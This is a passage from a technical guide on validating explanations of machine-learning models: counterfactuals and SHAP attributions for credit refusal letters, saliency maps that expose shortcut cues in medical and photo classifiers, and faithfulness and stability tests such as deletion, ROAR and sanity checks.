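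Suppose the cut-off is 0.20 and the applicant with an estimate of 0.34 has a debt ratio of 45 per cent and four late payments. The search might find that either two fewer late payments or a debt ratio of 29.6 per cent would have changed the decision. Only the debt ratio is useful as advice, because nobody can undo a late payment. The developers should therefore set the search to change only features that a person can change, and only in the direction they can change them. The counterfactual then concerns debt, although late payments have the largest attribution. The two explanations don't conflict, because an attribution measures how much a feature contributed to the estimate, while a counterfactual describes a change that would alter the decision.

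Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have secured the loan. If the model also used the debt ratio, that statement might be wrong, because a higher income also lowers the ratio. A search that changed income but held the debt ratio fixed would describe an impossible applicant. The lender has to build such dependencies into the search.

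A boosted tree model's output changes in steps, so a counterfactual often lies just past a threshold. A letter that rounds 29.6 per cent up to 30 could be false, because the model may still refuse the applicant at 30 per cent. A validator can catch this by running the model on the values printed in the letter instead of the ones the search produced. An applicant who follows the advice may also apply again a year later, after the lender has retrained the model, so the letter should describe the decision already taken and not promise a future one.

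### What firms use, and a test with known answers

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75 per cent used AI, and 81 per cent of those used an explainability method. Feature importance was the most common method, at 72 per cent, followed by Shapley values at 64 per cent. More than half used three or more methods. Boosted trees like the lender's were the most common type of model, at 32 per cent of use cases.

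These figures count firms rather than models, so a bank that had once run SHAP on a single model could count as a user. They also predate a rapid change in the kinds of AI firms use. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the 196 firms in the regulators' next survey, from October 2026, used AI. Generative AI made up 56 per cent of all reported systems, and the methods described here do not easily apply to models that write text. The regulators warn against comparing the two surveys directly because their respondents and scope differed.

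Third parties supplied 39 per cent of the systems in the 2026 survey, and 53 per cent of those that firms considered highly material. A bank may be unable to use TreeSHAP on these systems, because the method needs access to the model's trees and the vendor may not disclose them. The bank can still run Kernel SHAP, LIME or permutation importance on any model it can query often enough.

An explanation method's popularity isn't evidence of its accuracy, and accuracy is hard to check on real borrowers because nobody knows the true importance of each feature. Alonso and Carbó, two economists at the Banco de España, therefore generated artificial credit data in which they set the importances themselves. They trained boosted trees and deep neural networks to predict default, ranked the features with SHAP and with permutation importance, and measured how closely each ranking matched the true one.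 They also compared the sizes of the importances.

SHAP was generally more accurate than permutation importance, particularly for boosted trees. But the reliability of both methods could vary significantly with the dataset and the model, so a lender can't cite this result as proof that SHAP works on its own portfolio.

The test was also easier than real credit work in one respect, because its artificial features were only weakly correlated, as Alonso and Carbó acknowledge. They judged explanations against each feature's importance in the data, not in the model. If a neural network had failed to learn that a feature mattered, an explanation that correctly ranked it low would have counted as an error. The economists trained the models carefully to limit this problem and checked how far predictive performance affected the results, but the study still measures whether explanations recover the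 truth about borrowers, not whether they are faithful to a particular model.

A lender can easily copy this procedure by generating data with about the same number of applicants, default rate and correlations as its own portfolio, assigning each feature's importance, and checking whether its chosen explanation method recovers those values.

### Reading the output as a validator

Before anyone looks at a plot, the validator should ask credit experts to write down the direction of effect they expect for each feature, because experts who have already seen the plots can usually find an explanation that fits them. More late payments and a higher debt ratio should raise the estimated risk, and a longer account history should usually lower it. The validator then compares these expectations with the ALE or partial dependence curves and with a plot of each feature's SHAP values against its actual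 values.

Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, recommend features whose effect runs in one direction, because they are easier to understand. They also suggest changing inputs slightly to see how the prediction responds. A small change in income should not greatly change creditworthiness unless something else, such as debt, also changes a lot. ICE plots are useful for finding such jumps.

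When a feature moves the estimate in an unexpected direction, the developers need to investigate whether the model or the experts are wrong. If the model is wrong, they can retrain it with a monotonic constraint, a setting that prevents the estimate from falling as late payments rise. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) does this with boosted trees on credit card data and uses plots to confirm that the constraint worked. Such a constraint would have stopped the pneumonia model from treating asthma as protective, but the model might still have learned the same pattern through a related feature, such as a record of asthma medicine.

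Simple curves of each feature's effect offer only limited reassurance about a model, because they can partly reflect how people prepared the data. *An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring* (2020) found that almost every feature in a Brazilian credit model had a one-directional effect. The paper explains that developers had probably designed the features for linear models, which work best with such effects.

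The validator should next check for leakage, where a feature contains information about the outcome that the lender would not have when making a real decision. The usual sign is one feature with surprisingly high importance. For instance, a count of calls from the collections department predicts default extremely well because the calls begin after payments stop. The validator should find out when the lender recorded each of the top features and remove any recorded after the decision. Credit limits are a less obvious case. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* uses them as an input but warns that a real scoring model probably would not, because they could leak the outcome. A bank bases a customer's limit partly on its own view of that customer's risk.

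A proxy is a feature that stands in for something else. Sudjianto and Zhang give the example of a customer's location, which may correlate with default but have no causal effect once the model accounts for income and credit history. Location can also stand in for race. An attribution shows how heavily the model relies on location, but not what location represents. To find out, the validator has to test how well location and the other features predict the protected characteristic, where the lender may lawfully hold or estimate that characteristic.

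Comparing groups is one of the best uses of SHAP, because the attributions add up. As long as the lender uses the same background data for everyone, the gap between two groups' average predictions equals the sum of the gaps in their average attributions. Suppose people who moved to the country in the past five years have an average estimated risk of 0.14, against 0.11 for everyone else. The gap of 0.03 might break down like this:

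| Feature | Gap in average attribution |
|---|---|
| Account age | +0.020 |
| Debt ratio | +0.015 |
| Late payments | −0.005 |
| Total | +0.030 |

Recent arrivals in this example pay on time slightly more often than other applicants, and most of the gap in scores comes from their short account histories. The validator would then check whether a short history predicts default as well for recent arrivals as for lifelong residents. The breakdown cannot show this, so the validator needs the default rates at each score for both groups. If short histories predict default less well for recent arrivals, account age may be a proxy for national origin, and US law forbids lenders from discriminating on that basis.

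Refusal reasons come from the local attributions. The software selects the features that raised the applicant's risk, combines those that describe the same problem, ranks them and puts the largest into plain sentences. For the applicant in the hand calculation, the letter would list the number of late payments first, then debt payments relative to income. Account age contributed only 0.015 of the 0.24, which is hard to call a principal reason. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

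The background data for this calculation should match the reference group the lender has chosen for its refusal letters. Otherwise, the letters may list the reasons in the wrong order.

Some firms may prefer to give percentages. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example from insurance supervisors in which a customer learns that driving history had a 40 per cent impact on the premium, vehicle type 30 per cent and location 20 per cent. The loan applicant's figures would be about 56 per cent for late payments, 38 for debt ratio and 6 for account age. Percentages work here because all three attributions are positive. Attributions of 0.30 and −0.06 would also total 0.24, but the larger one would have an impact of 125 per cent, which no customer could interpret. A ranked list of reasons avoids this problem.

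## Using explanations to find wrong cues in image models

Feature attribution also works on image models. Since a single pixel means nothing by itself, the software colours each pixel by its attribution and overlays the result on the image as a heat map, or saliency map. Testers use these maps largely to look for wrong cues, also called shortcuts or spurious correlations. For example, a hospital's label on an X-ray can predict a disease in the data but has nothing to do with the disease itself.

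### How heat maps are made

The simplest heat map shows each pixel's gradient, which measures how much the model's score for a class would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all pixels.

Gradients fail to show an input's importance when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, a small change doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is not 0.

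Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image, fades the real image in by small steps and collects the gradient at each step. If F is the model's score, x the image and x′ the baseline, the attribution for pixel i is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The number α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full image). In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. Like Shapley values, the attributions add up to a fixed total, here the image's score minus the baseline's score. Computing the attributions for one image takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

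The usual baseline for images is solid black. If a pixel is also black in the real image, its difference from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is zero, and so is its attribution, however much the model depends on it. The model could therefore rely on a black border as a wrong cue without the border ever appearing on the map. A validator can rerun the map with a different baseline, or use expected gradients, which average the result over many baseline images. Baselines are the image equivalent of background data and belong in the validation record for the same reason.

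Integrated gradients is unique only within a class of methods and under particular sets of conditions, though suppliers sometimes present it as the one mathematically correct method. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives corrected proofs of the narrower result.

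*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a coarser kind of map for convolutional networks, which detect patterns in small patches of an image and combine them layer by layer. The last convolutional layer produces a set of grids, each showing where one complex pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its effect on the class score and adds the grids. In ResNet-50, a common network, the grids have 7 × 7 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so one cell covers about 32 × 32 pixels. A map this coarse can highlight the lower left corner of an image but may not separate a small tag from the tissue beside it.

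### Asking about a named concept

Someone still has to look at a heat map and decide what the bright area is. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced, starts from a concept that the tester names, such as stripes:

1. Collect images that show stripes and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces.
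3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction that leads from "random" to "stripes" is the concept activation vector.
4. Take images of one class, such as zebras, and check for each whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score.

The TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score is the share of zebra images for which shifting the model's internal activations slightly towards the concept "striped" would raise its score for "zebra". To see what scores arise by chance, the tester repeats the procedure with random images in place of the striped example images. TCAV can detect concepts that have no fixed place in the image, but only those the tester thought to test.

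### Two wrong cues that heat maps exposed

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises local patterns in an image and gives the summary to a linear model. Both were scored on average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. The network was better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.12 per cent against 59.99, but the two were almost level for horses, at 81.60 and 80.45 per cent.

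The team made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the model to assign each pixel a share of the output score. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag naming the copyright holder. Nobody had noticed the tags when the benchmark was set up. The test photographs had the same tags as the training ones, so relying on them raised the older classifier's score.

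The team then erased the tag from a horse photograph. The older classifier no longer found a horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier labeled it a horse. These edits show that the tag could determine the older classifier's answer, but a few examples can't establish how often it did.

The network, too, relied on a wrong cue. It needed square images, so the developers had padded the edges of the others, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had read heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing that the network used this padding. They found it only with SpRAy, a program that sorts large numbers of heat maps into groups with similar patterns. Changing the padding method then had a strong effect on the network's output.

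During the pandemic, developers produced many models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt typical models and audited them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their first dataset followed common practice by combining 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one US hospital with 408 X-rays with COVID-19 that other people had collected from journal figures and websites. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. Their second dataset took both kinds of image from the same region of Spain.

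DeGrave and colleagues report that the models reached AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the sources they were trained on, but 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. The models therefore lost about half of their advantage over chance, including those trained on the Spanish data, which the team had expected to be safer.

The fall in accuracy showed that something was wrong, and the heat maps suggested a cause. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, arrows, image edges and shoulders. The team also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. Besides altering the lungs, the network added or removed markers and changed the image borders.

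To check the markers' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the probability from about one in a million to 50 per cent. For the positive image they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of nearly 99 per cent. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few had as large an effect (p = 0.005 and 0.001). In another negative image they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images. This raised the log-odds by about 6.5, again more than nearly all random patches did, but the predicted probability remained below 1 per cent. Because a cue can have a statistically clear effect without changing the decision, a validator should report both the effect and whether the decision changed.

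### When nobody suspects the cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted wrong cues in training images to test whether heat maps could reliably reveal them. They used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. In each task, they added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

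To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They classed the model as relying on the cue if more than 85 per cent switched. For comparison, they used sound models, in which fewer than 10 per cent switched for any cue.

They then compared heat maps of images containing the tag with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and over 0.75 is high.

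| Task | Method | Model relies on the tag | Model does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee | Gradients | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | Gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For dog breeds, plain gradient maps looked more like evidence of a fault when the model had none than when it was faulty. Integrated gradients always give a score of zero to any input that has no mathematical effect on the output, but this is little help here because a network that makes no practical use of a tag will usually still respond slightly to its pixels.

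A heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and Adebayo and colleagues found that when the tester has only images without the tag, the maps give no reliable sign of the fault. None of the heat-map methods detected the blur, even when it was present and the researchers knew about it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they tested only for ordinary medical concepts, its scores for the faulty and sound models were not statistically distinguishable.

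The study also had 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). Some saw heat maps, some saw TCAV scores and some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, while a control group saw only predictions. Participants who had not been warned about wrong cues gave the faulty model a median of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2. The explanations made people more doubtful, but a tester who gave the model a 3 was undecided and would not have stopped it.

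This design is in one respect harsher than a typical audit, where held-out images usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same cues. The source tags came to light this way. A heat map can therefore reveal an unsuspected cue if the cue is visible, occurs in the inspected images and looks out of place. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded to the study with a different way of scoring explanations and argued that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. But a measurable difference between the explanations of a faulty model and a sound one is of limited use to a validator who has no sound copy of the model to compare.

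### Newer evidence on hidden cues

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) searched 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish dataset for cues that nobody had planted. They covered the lungs with a rectangle, then trained and tested a network on what was left. The network still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. Networks trained on complete X-rays also did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. Some of the remaining information may be legitimate, since an enlarged heart lies partly outside the lungs and signs of fluid can sit at their edges, but the pneumonia result is hard to explain that way.

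Heat maps explained only some of this. SHAP maps showed that the network used pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart, which a doctor can easily recognise as a wrong cue. Other maps highlighted the edges of the image for no apparent reason. Sourget and colleagues point out that a map of one image may also miss noise that a scanner adds to all its images.

In photographs of the eye, heat maps highlighted the optic disc, which doctors examine for glaucoma, but further tests showed that the size of the visible disc area strongly affected the network's output. Disc size alone does not indicate glaucoma, so the network may have relied on a wrong cue within a medically relevant region. The cancer imaging review *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* advises treating a heat map centred on a plausible tumour region as a hypothesis for further validation.

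Several groups have tried to find unknown cues by analysing whole datasets. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up attributions within meaningful regions across many images, which revealed that a model relied on a cue that had very little effect on accuracy. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks regions by importance and compares the ranking with that of a second model, trained to predict a sensitive attribute. No one has to see the cue for this to work, but the tester has to suspect the attribute and have labels for it.

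Other methods don't require the tester to suspect a particular cue in advance. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a model's internal activations into concepts and flags those that would become stronger if the model's missed cases were corrected and weaker if its false alarms were corrected. The paper checks these flags against known biases. *S²COPE* (2026) uses 29,967 skin images in which coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside harmless lesions. Its program produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" without being given the name of the cue.

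The S²COPE classifier still relied on the cue after the researchers filtered the training data and retrained it. Pasting a patch into malignant images that the classifier had got right caused it to misclassify 74.9 per cent of them before the correction and 59.9 per cent afterwards.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under conditions common in medicine, with little data and very few images that break the false pattern. SpRAy struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. The newer methods improve on reading maps one by one, but none of this work shows that a model is free of wrong cues if a search finds none.

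### From heat map to controlled test

A tester who sees a suspicious heat map should turn it into a claim that a test could refute, such as "the tag raises the model's fracture score". The tester then changes the cue, keeps everything else as constant as possible and measures the output.

Covering the cue is the easiest change to make. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score can drop because the network has never seen an image with part of it covered, so the tester should also cover an area of the same size elsewhere. The cover itself can also reveal information. For example, a mask that follows the outline of the lungs still shows their shape, so Sourget and colleagues also used rectangles.

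Testers can also insert the cue and check whether the model's prediction changes. This is useful when two cues carry the same information, because a model may rely on either and lose little accuracy when the tester covers only one. The inserted cue has to look real, which generative models can help with. *RoentMod* adds a disease to healthy X-rays, discards the edited images that readers judged unrealistic, and measures how much a model's predictions change on the rest.

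Backgrounds need a different approach because every picture has one. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) used pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. In one of its training sets, the background matched the type of clothing 95 per cent of the time. One test set kept that pattern. In another, of 5,000 images, the backgrounds were random and matched only 10 per cent of the time. A model that recognises the clothes should score about the same on both test sets.

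Cues such as sharpness or contrast are spread across the image, so the tester cannot cover them up but can examine the data instead. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether networks that each detect one such property could separate COVID-19 X-rays from the rest. They could in COVIDx, a widely used open dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. If such a network can separate the images, the cue is available to a model, but the tester still has to find out whether the model uses it.

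Testing on data from another site can reveal wrong cues that nobody has thought of, because many are specific to one site. But DeGrave and colleagues found that some, such as the patient's position, also occurred in their second dataset, so a good external result can rest partly on a wrong cue. A poor external result does not show which cue is responsible, because patients and equipment also differ between sites. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers advised having every hospital contribute both positive and negative images, which would prevent a model from using the hospital to predict the answer.

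The validation record should present the test result as the finding and the heat map as the reason for running the test. The entry should give the hypothesis, the number of maps the tester had looked at, the change made to the images, the control and the threshold. The last three should be fixed before the test. The record should also include hypotheses that the test rejected, because the false alarms in the 2022 study show how easily a heat map can make a sound model look faulty.

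### An example with invented figures

A hospital is validating a model that detects hip fractures. On 12 of 40 heat maps, the brightest area is a corner tag reading "PORTABLE". Staff use the portable scanner for patients who can't stand, many of whom have a fracture. The validator takes 1,000 held-out X-rays, half of them with fractures, and runs each three times: unchanged, with the tag's corner covered, and with the opposite corner covered. The covers go on every image, tagged or not, so that the cover carries no information. The table gives the number of correct answers.

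| X-rays | Number | Unchanged | Tag corner covered | Opposite corner covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture, tag | 400 | 392 | 248 | 391 |
| Fracture, no tag | 100 | 60 | 60 | 59 |
| No fracture, tag | 50 | 20 | 46 | 20 |
| No fracture, no tag | 450 | 438 | 436 | 436 |
| Accuracy | 1,000 | 91.0% | 79.0% | 90.6% |

Covering the tag lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, and covering the other corner lowers it by 0.4, so the hypothesis holds. The overall figure understates the problem, because the model finds 452 of the 500 fractures with the tag visible but only 308, or about 62 per cent, with it covered. That is close to the 60 per cent it finds on scans that never had a tag, which suggests how it would perform in a hospital that doesn't label its portable scans. Covering the tag also cuts false alarms among tagged patients without a fracture from 30 to 4.

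The validator rejects the model. If the developers erase the tags and retrain it, covering the same corner again will not be enough, because the new model may have learned another sign of the portable scanner, such as the patient's position. The validator also needs new heat maps and results from a hospital that X-rays all its hip patients on the same machine.

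## Testing whether the explanations are accurate and stable

The hospital's covered-corner test resolved one suspicion about one model. A lender that prints reasons in refusal letters needs evidence that its explanations are accurate for ordinary applicants, including those whose cases raise no suspicion. The explanations also need to be stable, so that rerunning the software doesn't give an applicant a different reason.

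Faithfulness is hard to test because there are usually no right answers to compare an explanation with. A validator can check whether a borrower who was predicted to default later did so, but has no record of how much the model relied on late payments. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Most tests therefore change the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies.

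Inputs changed to test an explanation are often unlike anything the model saw in training, so the validator may learn little from the model's response to them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by defining an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of a change within a set tolerance and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. Developers can meet the second condition by hiding random inputs during training, but that produces a different model from the one a validator usually has to test.

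### Removing one feature at a time

The quickest check is whether the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, as they do for the applicant with an estimated risk of 0.34. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods built to add up pass this check by design. For this applicant, any other three numbers with the same total would also pass. A failure is more informative because it often means the software used the wrong output scale or background data.

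The test in the lender's faithfulness requirement is stricter. It measures how far the estimate falls, on average, when the tester removes feature i:

fallᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

| Feature | Attribution | Fall when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.135 | 0.17 |
| Debt ratio | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Account age | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.31 |

Both columns rank the features in the same order, so this applicant passes. The sizes differ because removing a feature removes all of any joint effect it has with another feature, while its Shapley value includes only half. The falls therefore count two joint effects twice, 0.06 for late payments with debt ratio and 0.01 for late payments with account age. This is why the falls add up to 0.31 and the Shapley values to 0.24.

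A correctly calculated attribution can still fail the removal test. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, construct a case with three features whose separate effects are 3, 2 and 1, where the first two overlap. If the overlap cancels 1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, but removing each feature on its own lowers the model's output by 1.5, 0.5 and 1. The second feature therefore ranks second by attribution and last by removal, because the removal test subtracts the whole overlap from each of the first two features, while Shapley values split it between them.

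### Deletion and insertion

With many features, testers usually remove them cumulatively. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two such tests for image models. The deletion test works like this:

1. Rank the features from most to least important according to the explanation.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value and run the model.
3. Keep that replacement, replace the next feature, and continue until none is left.
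4. Plot the predictions and calculate the area under the curve.

If f₀ is the original prediction and fₖ the prediction after k replacements, the area for n features is:

area = (1/n) × Σ (fₖ₋₁ + fₖ)/2, for k = 1 to n

A good ranking makes the prediction fall early, so a small area is better. The insertion test starts with every feature neutral and restores them in order of importance, so a large area is better. These are the results for the loan applicant:

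| Order tested | Predictions during deletion | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, debt, age | 0.34, 0.17, 0.11, 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.247 |
| Debt, late payments, age | 0.34, 0.22, 0.11, 0.10 | 0.183 | 0.233 |
| Age, debt, late payments | 0.34, 0.32, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.247 | 0.167 |

The order given by the attributions scores best of all six possible orders on both tests. The average deletion area over the six is 0.204, which is the expected area for an order chosen at random. A report should include this average, because an area of 0.167 is hard to interpret without it.

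Both tests use only the ranking of the attributions, so they would not detect attributions that were all twice too large. The scores also depend on the neutral value. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if a tester restores an oval patch of pixels onto a plain canvas, the model may mistake it for a balloon. They therefore insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred area contains from its surroundings.

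For tabular data, a tester can use a similar real case as the reference. In a test on house prices in Bangalore, Hama and colleagues replaced the features of one house with those of another that differed in at least 12 features but was otherwise close to it. Using a similar house made the resulting mixtures less unrealistic. Kernel SHAP gave the best feature rankings overall on this data and on a particle-physics dataset.

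Some scores can be computed for only part of the sample, so a validator should check how many cases each average includes. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), a study of six models that detect whether a driver's eyes are open, ran deletion on 500 images per model. One version of the insertion score required a large enough gap between the predictions for the original and the neutral image, and only 49 images met this condition for all six models.

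### When faithfulness tests disagree

Two related tests judge a short list of reasons instead of a full ranking. For a list R, they are:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R)

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depends on the listed features, and low sufficiency means those features are enough to support it. If the lender lists only late payments, comprehensiveness is 0.17 and sufficiency is 0.34 − 0.20 = 0.14. Listing only the debt ratio gives 0.12 and 0.18, so late payments score better on both measures.

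Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also conflict. Suppose a file records the same missed payment in two fields, and the model predicts a high risk if either is filled in. An explanation that lists only the first field has perfect sufficiency, because that field alone keeps the prediction high, but zero comprehensiveness, because the second field keeps the prediction high when the first is removed.

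Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The same is true of each of them and infidelity, a third test, which measures how well the attributions predict changes in the output. Adapted to the removal of a set of features S, infidelity is:

infidelity = average over S of [Σ φᵢ − (f(x) − f(x without S))]², with the sum over the features in S

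For the three single removals in the credit example, the errors are 0.035, 0.03 and 0.005, so the typical error is about 2.7 percentage points. That may be acceptable for a ranked list of reasons, but not for a display where officers are likely to subtract attributions from the estimate.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because the general idea of faithfulness doesn't specify what an explanation means. The tester has to determine that from how the explanation is used. In a refusal letter, the explanation means that the listed factors were principal reasons for the decision, so the removal test fits its purpose better than the sufficiency test. The tester should add or remove related fields together as one factor, which also deals with the duplicated missed payment. Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, group features this way in a procedure for choosing refusal reasons.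 Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules on refusal letters justify some of the choices in that procedure but don't settle others.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reportedly withdrew its circulars on complex algorithms in 2025 without changing the duties under Regulation B.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar inputs can distort a deletion test. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on the damaged photographs still reached 63.53 per cent accuracy. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the first network failed largely because it had never seen such images.

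Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new models:

1. Calculate attributions for every training and test case.
2. In each case, replace the top t per cent of inputs with an average value.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training data and score them on the altered test data. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each setting.
4. Repeat the process with a random ranking.

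The comparison can be written as:

gain(t) = accuracy after random removal − accuracy after removal by attribution

A positive gain means the explanation found informative inputs better than a random ranking did. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients) were no better than the random ranking. Only some of the methods that combined the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image clearly beat it.

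Passing the test shows that the inputs contain information about the outcome, but not necessarily that the original model used them. The new models may also get the same information from other inputs. For example, if a lender removes total debt but leaves card balances, accuracy may barely change even though the original model relied on total debt.

An explanation can also score well on ROAR because of the shape of its map. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph at random. Retrained networks scored 71 per cent when the missing pixels were scattered and 28 per cent when they formed one rectangle. Neither pattern used information about a model, yet the rectangle would get a far better ROAR score. The team then blurred real attribution maps, which cannot add information about the model, and the average ROAR score improved in 76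 of 81 comparisons. A tester should therefore include random blocks among the controls.

### Randomising the model

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when the tester destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into two tests. In the first, the tester replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recalculates the map at each stage. In the second, the tester shuffles the training labels, trains a new model until it has memorised them, and explains the same test images with both models. A common measure for either test is the rank correlation between the two maps:

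ρ = correlation of rank(φ, trained model) with rank(φ, randomised model)

A value near 0 is a pass, and a value near 1 means that the map hardly depends on what the model learned. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, because the maps looked the same however much of the network was random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a model.

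Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several layers. The correlation stayed high when they ignored the sign of each attribution, but fell to zero almost immediately when they included it. Someone who looked only at the pictures could have mistaken the map of a randomised network for that of an intact one.

A pass shows only that the explanation depends on the model, because a wrong explanation can change too. A failure isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the weight test's results depend on the data. On tasks designed to control for this, guided backpropagation also passed.

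The lender's validator can shuffle the default labels, retrain the boosted trees and recalculate the attributions. This test does not require a model with layers of weights. If late payments are still the main reason given for nearly the same applicants, the explanations do not depend on what the model learned about default.

### Small changes to the input

Stability tests compare an applicant's explanation with those of near-identical applicants. If r is the largest change allowed, the worst case is:

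maximum sensitivity = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

In practice the tester makes perhaps 20 altered copies of an applicant's record, recalculates the attributions and reports both the largest and the average change. Each copy should describe an applicant who could exist, so the debt ratio can change from 45 to 44.8 per cent, but the number of late payments must remain a whole number.

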